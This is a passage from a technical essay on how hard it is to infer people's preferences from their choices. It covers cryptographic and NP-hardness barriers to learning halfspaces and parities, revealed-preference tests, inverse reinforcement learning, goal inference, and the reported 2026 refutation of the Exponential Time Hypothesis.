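Features in real markets are rarely products of one another, so a barrier for features that follow a bell curve would be more relevant. If the features of two options follow a bell curve, so do the differences between them. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren proved such a barrier in 2023, but for rules with a cutoff. We can't turn those rules into comparisons by adding a feature for the current home, because that feature never varies and so does not follow a bell curve.

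Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, removed the cutoff. Let opt be the error of the best weights. They proved that for any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most

opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c),

if LWE is subexponentially hard, meaning that no algorithm solves it in 2 to the power dᵃ steps for any fixed a below 1.

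Their proof turns a learner into a test for a continuous form of LWE:

1. Take records (x, y′), where x consists of d independent bell-curve features. Either y′ is the remainder of s·x + z after division by a small number T, where s is a secret direction and z is slight noise, or y′ is a random number between 0 and T. Under the assumption, no efficient test can tell which.
2. Turn each y′ into a choice, +1 if it lies in the lower half of its range and −1 if it lies in the upper half.
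3. Run the learner on these choices and check its predictor on fresh records.

If y′ was random, the choices are coin tosses and every predictor is right half the time. Otherwise, the choices form a square wave along the secret direction s, alternating between +1 and −1 in stripes of width T/2. On the positive side, the stripe nearest the origin is +1. The bell curve falls with distance from the origin, so each +1 stripe contains slightly more comparisons than the −1 stripe just beyond it. The same is true on the negative side with the signs reversed. A rule that predicts +1 when s·x is positive and −1 when it is negative is therefore right slightly more than half the time.

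Adding up these small surpluses gives the simple rule an accuracy of about 1/2 + T/10 when the noise is negligible. If T is a tenth of a standard deviation, that is about 51%. Huang and Juba prove a lower bound by writing the square wave as a sum of sine waves and keeping only the first.

A learner that always scored less than T/10 below the best weights would therefore score above 50% on the striped choices, and the test would succeed. The theorem follows because the continuous problem stays hard when T is only slightly smaller than 1/√(log d). The argument also covers improper learners.

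Like comparisons, these choices reverse when the options are swapped. Swapping turns x into −x, and since z is as likely to be negative as positive, we can reverse its sign too. If s·x + z leaves a remainder of r, then −(s·x + z) leaves T − r, which lies in the other half of the range and so gives the opposite choice.

But the choices do not form a ranking. For example, three options can lie at 0, T/3 and 2T/3 along the secret direction. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each difference is T/3. The first also beats the third, because −2T/3 leaves a remainder of T/3 when divided by T. When T is small, about a quarter of random triples form a cycle like this, the same share as if the person tossed a coin for every pair. The proof therefore leaves open whether the barrier remains for people whose choices come from a ranking.

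The best linear rule in these hard cases is also barely better than chance. The theorem shows that an observer may fail to detect a faint linear tendency, but it gives no reason to expect the observer to fail when a weighted sum predicts 88% of someone's choices. It also describes how the difficulty grows with the number of features, without establishing how hard the problem is at any particular number. Ignoring constants, 1/√(ln d) is 0.27 for a million features and still 0.07 for 10¹⁰⁰.

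### What an efficient observer can still achieve

When features follow a bell curve or one of many similar distributions, an efficient observer can keep its error within a constant multiple of opt, even when the errors in the choices are arbitrary. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows that a form of gradient descent does this for rules through the origin. For bell-curve features, a 2015 method by Amit Daniely gets within any fixed percentage of opt in polynomial time. If the best weights mispredict 5% of choices, for example, an observer can aim for 5.5%.

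This is compatible with Huang and Juba's theorem. If opt is 49%, allowing a tenth more raises the limit to 53.9%, which a coin flip meets with its 50% error rate. Huang and Juba note that nobody has proved a lower bound on the achievable multiple of opt.

Getting within a small fixed distance of opt takes much more computation. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method that takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, up to a constant in the exponent and a term that does not depend on d. The method fits a polynomial to the choices, finds the few directions in which the polynomial varies most, and searches for weights only among those. It gives the observer a set of weights and not just a predictor. For ε = 5%, though, 1/ε² is 400, so the running time is polynomial in d but far too long to be practical. Under Tiegel's lattice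 assumption, no method can do much better.

In practice, most people would run logistic regression. On a contrived source of options, it can be wrong in almost every case where the best weights are right. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that even on a well-behaved source, its error can be proportional to √opt, where opt is the error rate of the best weights, because a small cluster of confident mistakes shifts the fitted weights. But their lower bound is √opt/(60π), which exceeds opt only if the best weights err less than about once in 35,000 choices. If the density of the features is also smooth, logistic regression's error is roughly opt, and without smoothness, adding a second convex fitting step achieves the same.

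Less is known for yes-or-no features. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues gave the first method that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε when each feature is an independent coin toss. They prove that its error is proportional to opt^(1/25), and they think the power can probably be improved. Even if the constant of proportionality is 1, this error is below one half only if the best weights get fewer than one in 33 million choices wrong.

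### An odd number of features

Errors can also make an easy rule hard to infer. Suppose 200 yes-or-no features describe a flat, and a tenant accepts it if an odd number of 20 particular features are present. This rule is called a *parity*. Although there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of 20 features, an observer can find the rule almost instantly if the tenant makes no errors.

Let s_i be 1 if feature i is one of the hidden 20 and 0 otherwise. Each flat then gives an equation

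s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₂₀₀x₂₀₀ = y (modulo 2),

where y is 1 if the tenant accepted. If the features are coin tosses, about 220 flats almost certainly determine all 200 unknowns, and the observer solves for them by elimination, as in school algebra. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the cost as about md² steps for m equations in d unknowns, which is 8.8 million here.

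Now suppose the tenant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Elimination adds equations together, so their errors accumulate. A sum of 20 equations is correct with probability (1 + 0.8²⁰)/2, or 50.6%, and elimination adds up far more than 20. Finding the hidden features is now an instance of *learning parity with noise* (LPN).

The observer could still pick 200 flats and hope that all the answers are correct, which happens about once in 1.4 billion tries. A wrong solution is easy to spot because a false secret disagrees with fresh records half the time, while the true one disagrees only at the error rate (Peng, 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*). The attack takes roughly 10¹⁶ elementary steps, which is feasible, so 200 features are too few to protect this tenant. With 1,000 features, the observer would need about 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries.

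The best known methods for the general problem are only somewhat faster. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives their running times for n features and an error rate η as

- about e^(ηn), up to a constant in the exponent, when errors are rare;
- about 2^(n/log n), again up to a constant in the exponent, when the error rate is fixed.

The method for a fixed error rate groups records that agree on a whole block of features and adds them in pairs, so each addition cancels the block. The number of steps grows roughly as 2^(n/log n), which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 features. The method also needs nearly as many records as steps, far more than any person could supply. Mao adds that the problem is easier if only a few features matter, as with this tenant.

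The barrier depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the tenant still errs 10% of the time but never twice in a row. For any two successive flats, at least one of the equations is correct, so the product of their errors is always zero. Multiplying out that product gives an exact equation in the unknowns s_i and their products s_i s_j. If the observer treats every product as a new unknown, there are 20,100 unknowns, and elimination works again with enough records. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge developed this method, and *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) describes how the resources it needs depend on the pattern of the errors.

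The difficulty also depends on how the observer collects the data. Suppose the tenant compares two flats and the observer knows that she is not indifferent between them. Then one flat has an odd number of the hidden features and the other has an even number, so the features on which they differ include an odd number of the hidden 20. This gives the observer an equation that is correct even if she picks the wrong flat.

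Parities also explain why the best weights are hard to find for yes-or-no features. If the features are coin tosses, no single feature correlates with the tenant's decisions. Yet the linear rule "accept if at least 11 of the 20 hidden features are present" matches her true rule on 58.8% of flats, and matches her answers on 57% once she errs on 10% of them. As with the stripes, this happens because counts near the middle are the most common and the surpluses on either side of the cutoff add up. An observer who could quickly find a nearly best linear rule could therefore detect the hidden parity. In 2008, Kalai and colleagues used this connection to show that a method much faster than d^(1/ε²) for linear rules on yes-or-no features would also speed up LPN.

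### Methods that use only averages

Much of the evidence in this area concerns *statistical queries*. A statistical query returns the average of some function of the features and the choice, such as how often the tenant accepts flats with a balcony, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Statistical-query methods use only these averages, never individual records. Gradient descent, regression and most other common methods can work this way.

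For such methods, parities are hard to learn even without errors. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all flats, so they are uncorrelated. Therefore, for any query, at most 1/τ² parities would give an average more than τ away from what coin-toss choices would give. For all the others, the coin-toss average is an acceptable answer, and it doesn't help the observer tell which of them is right.

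With a million records, an observer can estimate an average to within about one part in a thousand. Each query then rules out at most a million candidates, so ruling out 1.6 × 10²⁷ of them takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ queries.

Elimination solves the same problem in 8.8 million steps because it uses exact equations from individual records. A statistical-query lower bound therefore does not rule out every efficient algorithm, as Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues stress. The bounds are more informative when the data contain errors, because elimination then fails. For linear rules with bell-curve features and arbitrary errors, the statistical-query bound is about d^(1/ε²), which matches the running time of the best known algorithms. Tiegel's lattice result extends nearly the same bound to algorithms of every kind.

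## How hard is it to find preferences that explain choices already made?

Economists often test a theory of how people decide by checking whether any preferences it allows could have produced every choice in a fixed record. They don't have to predict new choices. The test is easy under a theory in which people follow a single ranking, but NP-hard if the theory allows them two rankings.

### One ranking

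Suppose a diner picks one dish from each of several menus, and an observer draws an arrow from each chosen dish to every other dish on that menu. A single strict ranking explains the choices exactly when the arrows never form a loop, and a computer can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes an even simpler method for when the observer has seen the diner choose from every possible menu. The observer ranks the dish chosen from the full menu first, removes it, and repeats with the remaining dishes.

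Purchases carry more information because prices show what else the shopper could have afforded. Suppose coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and a shopper spends 8 on three packets of coffee and two of tea. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 8 on two packets of coffee and three of tea. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost 7. She therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain this.

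Sydney Afriat's test looks for loops of this kind. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives a fast method for computing Afriat's index, which measures how badly a record fails the test. The index is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget so that the contradictions disappear. Our shopper's index is 7/8, because with only 7 to spend, she would have had no money left after buying the other basket. For n purchases, the method takes about n^2.376 × log n steps.

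*A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* shows that if any utility function fits a shopper's record of purchases, then one that is easy to maximize also fits it. A shopper can therefore make purchases consistent with maximizing utility without solving a hard optimization problem.

### Rewards in a small environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is also easy if the environment is small and the observer knows how it works. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as a convex quadratic program. The unknowns are the rewards r(s, a) and the value V(s) of being in each situation. If the person takes action a in situation s and arrives in s′, the program requires

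V(s) = r(s, a) + β V(s′).

For every action b that the person did not take, leading to s″, it requires

V(s) ≥ r(s, b) + β V(s″) + 1.

The program allows violations of the second kind of requirement, with a penalty, to account for occasional mistakes. Among the rewards that satisfy the requirements, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. There is one requirement for each situation and action, so standard solvers run in polynomial time.

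For the person who walks to the park and stays there, with β = 0.9 and a high enough penalty for violations, the solution assigns rewards of 0.52 to staying in the park, −0.52 to staying at home, 0.03 to walking to the park and −0.03 to walking home. The observer's preference for small numbers selects this reward function from the many that explain the same behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the full set of rewards that fit a perfect planner as a polytope, a region with flat faces defined exactly by linear inequalities.

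### Two rankings

In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but steak tartare when the menu also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes explains both choices. The diner has a good reason, though, because a kitchen that can prepare frog's legs can probably be trusted with raw steak.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed explaining such choices with several rankings, where each choice must be the top option on its menu according to at least one of them. With n options, n − 1 rankings can explain any record of choices, but fewer may be enough. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and that an observer can quickly check a proposed set of rankings.

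The proof translates a seating puzzle into a record of choices. The puzzle is to seat guests at no more than K tables so that everyone at a table knows everyone else there. Each guest is assigned a dish and a menu. The menu offers that guest's dish, the dishes of all the guests they don't know, and a side dish that appears on no other menu. A single diner chooses from every menu and always picks the dish of the guest whose menu it is.

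Suppose Ann knows Bo, Bo knows Cy, Cy knows Di, and there are no other acquaintances. The record is then:

| Menu | Dishes on offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | A, C, D, side dish a | A |
| Bo's | B, D, side dish b | B |
| Cy's | C, A, side dish c | C |
| Di's | D, A, B, side dish d | D |

Ann and Cy are strangers, so each one's dish is on the other's menu. The diner picks A over C from Ann's menu and C over A from Cy's, and no single ranking can explain both choices. The same is true of any two strangers, so if one ranking explains the choices from several guests' menus, those guests must all know one another and can sit together.

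Conversely, any valid table gives a ranking. Ann and Bo can sit together, so neither one's dish is on the other's menu. A ranking that starts with A and B therefore explains both choices, and a ranking that starts with C and D explains the other two. Explaining the record takes exactly as many rankings as the party needs tables, so a fast method for finding the fewest rankings would also solve every seating puzzle quickly.

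Seating guests at three tables is the three-coloring problem from earlier, with lines joining strangers and a color for each table, so explaining a record with three rankings is NP-complete. But the seating puzzle is easy with two tables. We seat one guest, put all the guests they don't know at the other table, and continue until everyone has a seat or two strangers end up together. So this proof doesn't show whether explaining a record with two rankings is hard.

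Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that it is computationally hard to determine whether two rankings can explain a set of choices. The proof starts from a different puzzle, in which each switch must be set to on or off so that no listed group of three switches all have the same setting. A few menus for each switch force the observer to assign that switch to one of the two rankings. Each group of three also gets three options of its own. If all three switches had the same setting, one ranking would have to put the first option above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, which is impossible.

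The difficulty in these proofs also depends on gaps in the record. Apesteguia and Ballester show that if the observer has seen the diner choose one dish from every possible menu, trying every collection of rankings takes only slightly more than polynomial time in the size of the record, mostly because the record is enormous. With 15 options there are more than 32,000 menus, a number Demuynck considers far beyond any practical relevance.

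### Criteria in a fixed order

People may instead apply several criteria one after another. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, an arbitrator first rejects any option that is worse for everyone than another available option, then picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose c is better for everyone than a, while a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c. The arbitrator picks c over a, a over b, and b over c. These choices form a loop, although the procedure is simple.

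If each recorded choice is a single option, one can check in polynomial time whether two criteria applied in a fixed order explain the choices. Demuynck proved that the same problem is NP-complete with three or more criteria. The fixed order makes the problem easier, since two rankings are hard to find when either one may determine the choice from any given menu. Demuynck also found that a model in which people favor the status quo takes only polynomial time to test.

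### Mostly consistent people, households and games

When no single ranking explains every recorded choice, we can also drop some of the choices and look for a ranking that explains the rest. Cherchye and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent set of purchases whose size is within a constant factor of the largest.

The proof again uses acquaintances, this time to set prices. Each guest corresponds to a week in which the shopper spends 1 on one unit of that guest's good. In that week, another guest's good costs almost nothing if the two guests know each other and 2 if they don't. The purchases for two acquaintances contradict each other because the shopper could have afforded the other good in each week, while the purchases for two strangers are consistent because neither good was affordable in the other's week. Finding the largest consistent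 set of weeks therefore means finding the largest group of mutual strangers, which is known to be very hard even to approximate.

This result matters less for people who are mostly consistent. Suppose removing the right five weeks from a 100-week purchase record would eliminate every pair of weeks that directly contradict each other. Without knowing which five, an observer can find any contradictory pair, remove both weeks, and repeat until none remain. Each pair includes at least one of the five, so this removes at most ten weeks and keeps at least 90. Longer loops can be harder to remove, but direct contradictions cause severe difficulty only when much of the record is inconsistent.

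A household's purchases may reflect several people's preferences. In *The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior*, Demuynck (2011) studies whether each member can be given a ranking under which the joint choices are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available option is better for one member without being worse for another. If the record contains a single choice from each menu, such rankings always exist, because giving two members exactly opposite rankings makes every option Pareto optimal. Deciding whether such rankings exist is NP-complete if the record is supposed to list every Pareto-optimal option on each menu.

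Strategic choices are hard to explain too. Galambos (2018), in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some preferences would make the observed play in a set of games a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own move. Such results help explain why economists have struggled to find simple conditions for these theories. A condition like "the arrows never form a loop" would give a fast test for an NP-complete problem, which would mean that P equals NP.

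### Inferring goals from actions

Cognitive scientists study a similar problem because people seem to solve it all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that we infer people's goals by running a model of planning in reverse. An observer works out how likely the actions would be under each possible goal and applies Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

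Suppose someone walks toward a café and a bookshop, which seem equally likely destinations. They take a turn that café-goers take 60% of the time and bookshop-goers take 20%. The probability that they are going to the café rises to 75%.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes. Across three experiments, they judged a figure's goal as it moved, judged its earlier goal in retrospect, or predicted where it would go next. Models based on approximately rational planning matched these judgments well, as long as they allowed for goals that change or have intermediate steps where needed. The calculation is small when there are only a few possible destinations, but the researchers note that inverse planning is significantly harder than planning, because an observer may have to search a very large space of possible explanations.

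Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, studied the general case, in which a person can pursue several goals at once and the observer wants to find the most probable combination. There are about a million combinations of 20 possible goals, and about 10³⁰ of 100. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, then asked which restrictions would make it tractable.

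One such limit is to have few goals, each with few possible values. Both numbers must be small, because three goals with a million possible values each give 10¹⁸ combinations. According to *Intentional communication*, which builds on this analysis, the problem is also tractable if the best explanation is very probable. If the best combination has probability p, a search that settles one goal at a time can abandon any partial combination whose probability is below p. At most 1/p partial combinations then remain at each stage, or two if p is 0.5. The search also needs a fast way to compute these probabilities.

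A shorter record of choices is not known to make the problem tractable, as Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) point out in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, which examines the idea that shared customs make people easier to understand. Habits and rituals might limit how many goals someone pursues at once, but Zeppi and Blokpoel could not identify a cultural mechanism that limits the number of possible values for each goal.

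Even if people only approximate the most probable explanation, the task may still be hard. *Intentional communication* notes that many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate, but it only conjectures that this holds for its own models of goal inference. People read each other's intentions quickly, which therefore suggests that everyday cases fall within the tractable limits or that people use some other method.

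### The cost of planning inside the search

Calculating P(actions | goal) requires planning, and so does testing each candidate reward in IRL. A typical IRL method alternates between two steps. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does much better than the current imitation, then trains a new imitation to do well under that reward, which is a full reinforcement learning problem.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the method searches far more than it needs to. A driver turns left at every junction of a branching road. The method may propose a reward of 1 for reaching some other endpoint, and the learner then has to find that endpoint. If each route has 30 junctions, there are about a billion endpoints. Yet after seeing a few trips, anyone could imitate the driver by always turning left.

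The underlying task is easy, but the standard method can waste many trials on it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with |A| actions and T steps, this method can need a number of trials that grows as |A|ᵀ. They avoid this by starting the learner in situations that the demonstrator visited. One version learns what to do at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, so it never has to search the whole tree of possible action sequences. The number of trials then grows only polynomially with T.

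Starting the learner in states the demonstrator visited gives a weaker guarantee. An average training error of ε per step can reduce the total reward by up to εT² over T steps, because one early mistake can lead the learner to states the demonstrator never reached. With 30 steps and an average error of 0.001, the loss could reach 0.9. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tried mixing these starts with ordinary ones, and found that the mixture learned faster than standard IRL in simulated control tasks.

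### When the observer doesn't know the environment

An observer who doesn't know how the environment works has to collect data about it as well as about the person. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that estimating the full set of rewards that fit takes on the order of

(H³ |S| |A| / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + |S|)

samples, where H is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The requirement grows with the square of the number of situations, which is manageable for a park but not for a city. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that the number of samples must still grow with the number of situations even if the environment has a simple linear structure, unless the observer already knows how the demonstrator behaves everywhere.

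Computation can also be an obstacle. In the environments that Golowich and colleagues built to separate exploration from prediction, each observation gives a faint hint about the hidden state. A predictor can compare each hint with its label, but an explorer has no labels and must compare hints with each other. If each hint is right 51% of the time, a comparison of two hints is right only 50.02% of the time. Under their assumption about noisy parities, extracting such a weak signal takes far more computation.

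An IRL method that has to learn how the environment responds to every kind of behavior can run into this obstacle even if each prediction task is easy. But the theorem does not show that IRL is hard, because its environments contain no demonstrator, and demonstrations lead the learner to places it might never find alone. Golowich and colleagues also list cases in which prediction is enough, such as when the available data already cover the environment or when actions have no random effects. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, add that under mild conditions prediction is also enough if the learner can return to any situation it has already seen.

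How much an observer needs to explore depends on the purpose. An observer can copy a driver's usual route just by predicting the next turn. But to work out which way the driver would go if a bridge closed, the observer also has to know where the other roads lead, and the demonstrations may not show this.

### Hard to explain, easy to predict

Choices can be easy to predict even when it is hard to find preferences that explain them. In the seating puzzle, each menu has a side dish that appears on no other menu, and the diner always picks the main dish that goes with it. An observer who notices this can predict every choice, even if finding the fewest rankings that explain those choices would take too long to be feasible.

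Past choices can also be easy to explain even when new ones are hard to predict. No efficient observer can predict how the person with pseudorandom utilities will choose between new options, but sorting the options is enough to explain any record of that person's past choices.

Even a successful explanation may predict little. If two rankings explain a diner's past choices, they narrow the choice from a new menu to at most two dishes, but the model doesn't determine which ranking will apply. To predict that, the observer needs a feature of the menu, such as the presence of frog's legs, that shows which ranking the diner is using. The observer can also use that feature to split the record of past choices in two and easily find each ranking separately.

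The hardness results also concern exact explanations of worst-case records. A single careless choice can make a record impossible to explain, but a predictor can ignore it. Nobody has shown that people's actual records resemble seating puzzles. In a 2010 working version of the same research, *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck recommends turning these tests into integer programs, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. These solvers can take exponential time in the worst case but often solve moderate-sized problems quickly.

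NP-hardness matters more to someone who wants the explanation itself. An economist who claims that no two rankings could have produced a record of choices has to rule out every pair, and no known method does this quickly for all records. The result does not limit improper learning, but it does limit proper learning, because an efficient learner that always returned two nearly correct rankings could be used to solve the switch puzzle.

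## Which unproved assumptions do these barriers rest on, and do they still hold?

Every barrier so far depends on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. In 2026, AI systems refuted a well-known assumption of this kind and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. How these results affect learning depends on which assumption each barrier rests on.

| What is hard for an efficient observer | Assumption |
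|---|---|
| Predicting choices that follow an arbitrary short program, even after an interview | One-way functions exist |
| Predicting choices that follow a Boolean formula, finite automaton or threshold circuit | RSA is secure, factoring Blum integers is hard, or recognizing quadratic residues is hard (any one is enough) |
| Predicting a preference that depends on about log n features, or that follows a flowchart | Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's encryption systems are secure |
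| Predicting choices that follow more than log n checklists joined by "or" | Random K-SAT is hard |
| The same for any growing number of checklists | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Predicting choices that follow a growing number of weighted tests, or a weighted sum with arbitrary errors | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Predicting choices that follow a weighted sum with uneven errors | LWE is hard |
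| Getting very close to the best weights when features follow a bell curve | LWE is subexponentially hard |
| Predicting the scores of a network with two hidden layers | Learning with Rounding, a relative of LWE, is hard |
| Finding a parity when some answers are wrong | LPN is hard |
| Stating three checklists, or finding two rankings that explain past choices | P ≠ NP (or, for learners that use randomness, no fast randomized algorithm solves every problem in NP) |

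Some of these assumptions imply others. If any one of the factoring, RSA, LWE, LPN or local generator problems is hard, then one-way functions exist and the barrier for short programs holds. With LPN, for example, the one-way function takes a secret set of bits, a matrix of random coefficients and a few errors, and outputs the matrix and the resulting sums, a few of which are wrong. Computing the sums is quick, but inverting the function means finding the secret. If P = NP, every assumption in the table fails, because an observer who can quickly check a proposed key, factor or secret could also find one quickly.

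### Why nobody has proved them

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which researchers are far from doing. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs very large circuits. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates. But the best lower bounds for specific functions are only slightly above 3n gates (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026, *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*).

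Pseudorandom functions help explain the lack of progress. Razborov and Rudich observed in the 1990s that many proofs of lower bounds contain a test for hard functions. The test takes the full table of a function's outputs and quickly checks for a property that a good share of all functions have, but that no function with a small circuit has. It would often accept a truly random table but always reject a pseudorandom function, which has a small circuit. No efficient test can tell a sufficiently secure pseudorandom function from a random one. So if such functions exist, which would make some preferences unlearnable, this common kind of proof cannot show that any function needs large circuits.

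### Learning and cryptography stand or fall together

If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient observer could learn almost every preference rule that an efficient process is likely to produce. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved a result of this kind in 1990.

To see why, imagine a population in which some efficient random process gives each person a 256-bit rule k. Let f_k(x) be that person's choice in comparison x, and define a function g that turns a rule and a list of comparisons into the record an observer would see:

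g(k, x₁, …, x_m) = (x₁, f_k(x₁), …, x_m, f_k(x_m)).

This function is easy to compute, so if one-way functions don't exist, some efficient algorithm can invert it on nearly all typical records. Inverting it means finding a rule k′ that reproduces every choice in the record. After about 3,640 comparisons, any such rule almost certainly predicts well, so the observer can use k′ without searching through 2²⁵⁶ rules.

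The argument also works in reverse. If no efficient observer can learn the typical rules in some population, then g is hard to invert, at least on a noticeable share of records, and cryptographers know how to turn such a function into a fully one-way function. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton used this reverse argument in 1993 to build ciphers and pseudorandom generators directly from rules that are hard to learn. Together with the earlier proof that pseudorandom functions are unlearnable, this shows that some efficient process produces rules that are typically hard to learn if and only if one-way functions exist.

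This changes little if the person is inconsistent. We can add the person's random slips to the inputs of g, but then many combinations of rules and slips may produce the same record, and relying on a single one could mislead the observer. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that without one-way functions, an observer can efficiently draw a nearly random sample from all the combinations that fit. The observer draws many of them, works out what each implies about the next choice, and predicts the choice that most of them imply. These predictions are about as accurate as any that could be made by someone who knew the process that produced the population and had unlimited computing power. In 2023 Hirahara and Nanashima showed that the observer does not need to know that process, and extended the result to agnostic learning.

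The guarantee covers typical rules, so a few people could still have rules that nobody can learn. It may also hold only for certain key lengths, though infinitely many of them, because a function isn't one-way if someone can invert it at infinitely many lengths. The equivalence concerns efficient rules in general, and a narrower kind of rule, such as a single checklist, can be easy to learn whether or not one-way functions exist.

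### Why P ≠ NP is not known to be enough

The barriers to prediction assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Deriving the barriers from P ≠ NP would be better, but P ≠ NP could be true even if nobody can generate hard puzzles along with their solutions, and in that case one-way functions would not exist.

In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explained why the usual method of proof is unlikely to close this gap. A reduction like the coloring argument rules out only proper learners. To rule out improper learners, a reduction has to turn the puzzle into a source of labeled examples whose labels some efficient rule can predict if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

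A source of labeled examples whose labels can be predicted only if a puzzle has a solution would let someone prove that the solution exists without revealing it. A skeptic would draw examples from the source, hide the labels and ask the other person to predict them. Correct predictions would show that a solution exists, but the skeptic would learn nothing else, having already seen the labels. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao used this connection to show that several common kinds of reduction from NP-hard problems would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems that starts with P and NP, with each class containing the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some point, which most researchers believe does not happen.

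More elaborate reductions, which query the learner over a few rounds and use its earlier answers, could still work. But they would also show how to build a one-way function from any NP problem that is hard on typical instances. Cryptographers have long tried and failed to do this. The result limits methods of proof, so P ≠ NP may still imply that some preference rules are unlearnable.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

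The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the diner's puzzle with three decisions per course. The task is to determine whether a diner with some taste in n ingredients would reject every course on a list. Trying every taste takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, for some fixed δ above zero, no method can always finish in fewer than 2^(δn) steps.

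In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this with algorithms that their models had found. For any fixed number of decisions per course, the algorithms count all the tastes that reject every course, in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains a version of OpenAI's method with a small example, which we can translate to the restaurant. One course has neither garlic nor chili, and another has neither chili nor lime. A taste rejects both courses if it favors garlic or chili and also favors chili or lime, as five of the eight possible tastes do.

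Counting them would be easier if the two conditions had no ingredient in common, because we could then count for each condition separately and multiply. The method gets there by changing the puzzle gradually:

1. Write g, c and l for garlic, chili and lime, each 1 if the taste favors it and 0 if not. Give each condition of the form "a or b" the score a + b − ab, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
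2. In the second condition, replace c by (1 − T)c + Tl. At T = 0 nothing has changed. At T = 1 the condition depends only on lime.
3. For each taste, multiply the two scores, then add up the results for all eight tastes. The total is 5 − 2T.
4. At T = 1 the puzzle splits in two, so the total is the product of two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle.

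In larger puzzles, the total is a polynomial of higher degree, and the method has to compute the polynomial's value and some of its rates of change at several points where the puzzle nearly splits. Most of the ingenuity is in doing this in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

The refutation of ETH removes the basis for many lower bounds. ETH implied that three-coloring a graph of n points takes a number of steps exponential in n, as does finding the largest group of mutual strangers among n guests, the problem behind the result on mostly consistent shoppers. Both problems now have subexponential algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that problems with a global requirement, such as that all the chosen points be connected, do not clearly benefit.

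Most of the lost bounds have close substitutes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 hypothesis that, for any fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every satisfiability puzzle of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this because they divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any power of n. Under this hypothesis, three-coloring n points still takes more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps.

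### Why the learning barriers survive

None of the barriers in the table assumes ETH. Most require only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. P versus NP remains open, and the new running times are far above polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is about 0.71n for a puzzle with a million variables and still 0.36n for one with 10¹⁰⁰.

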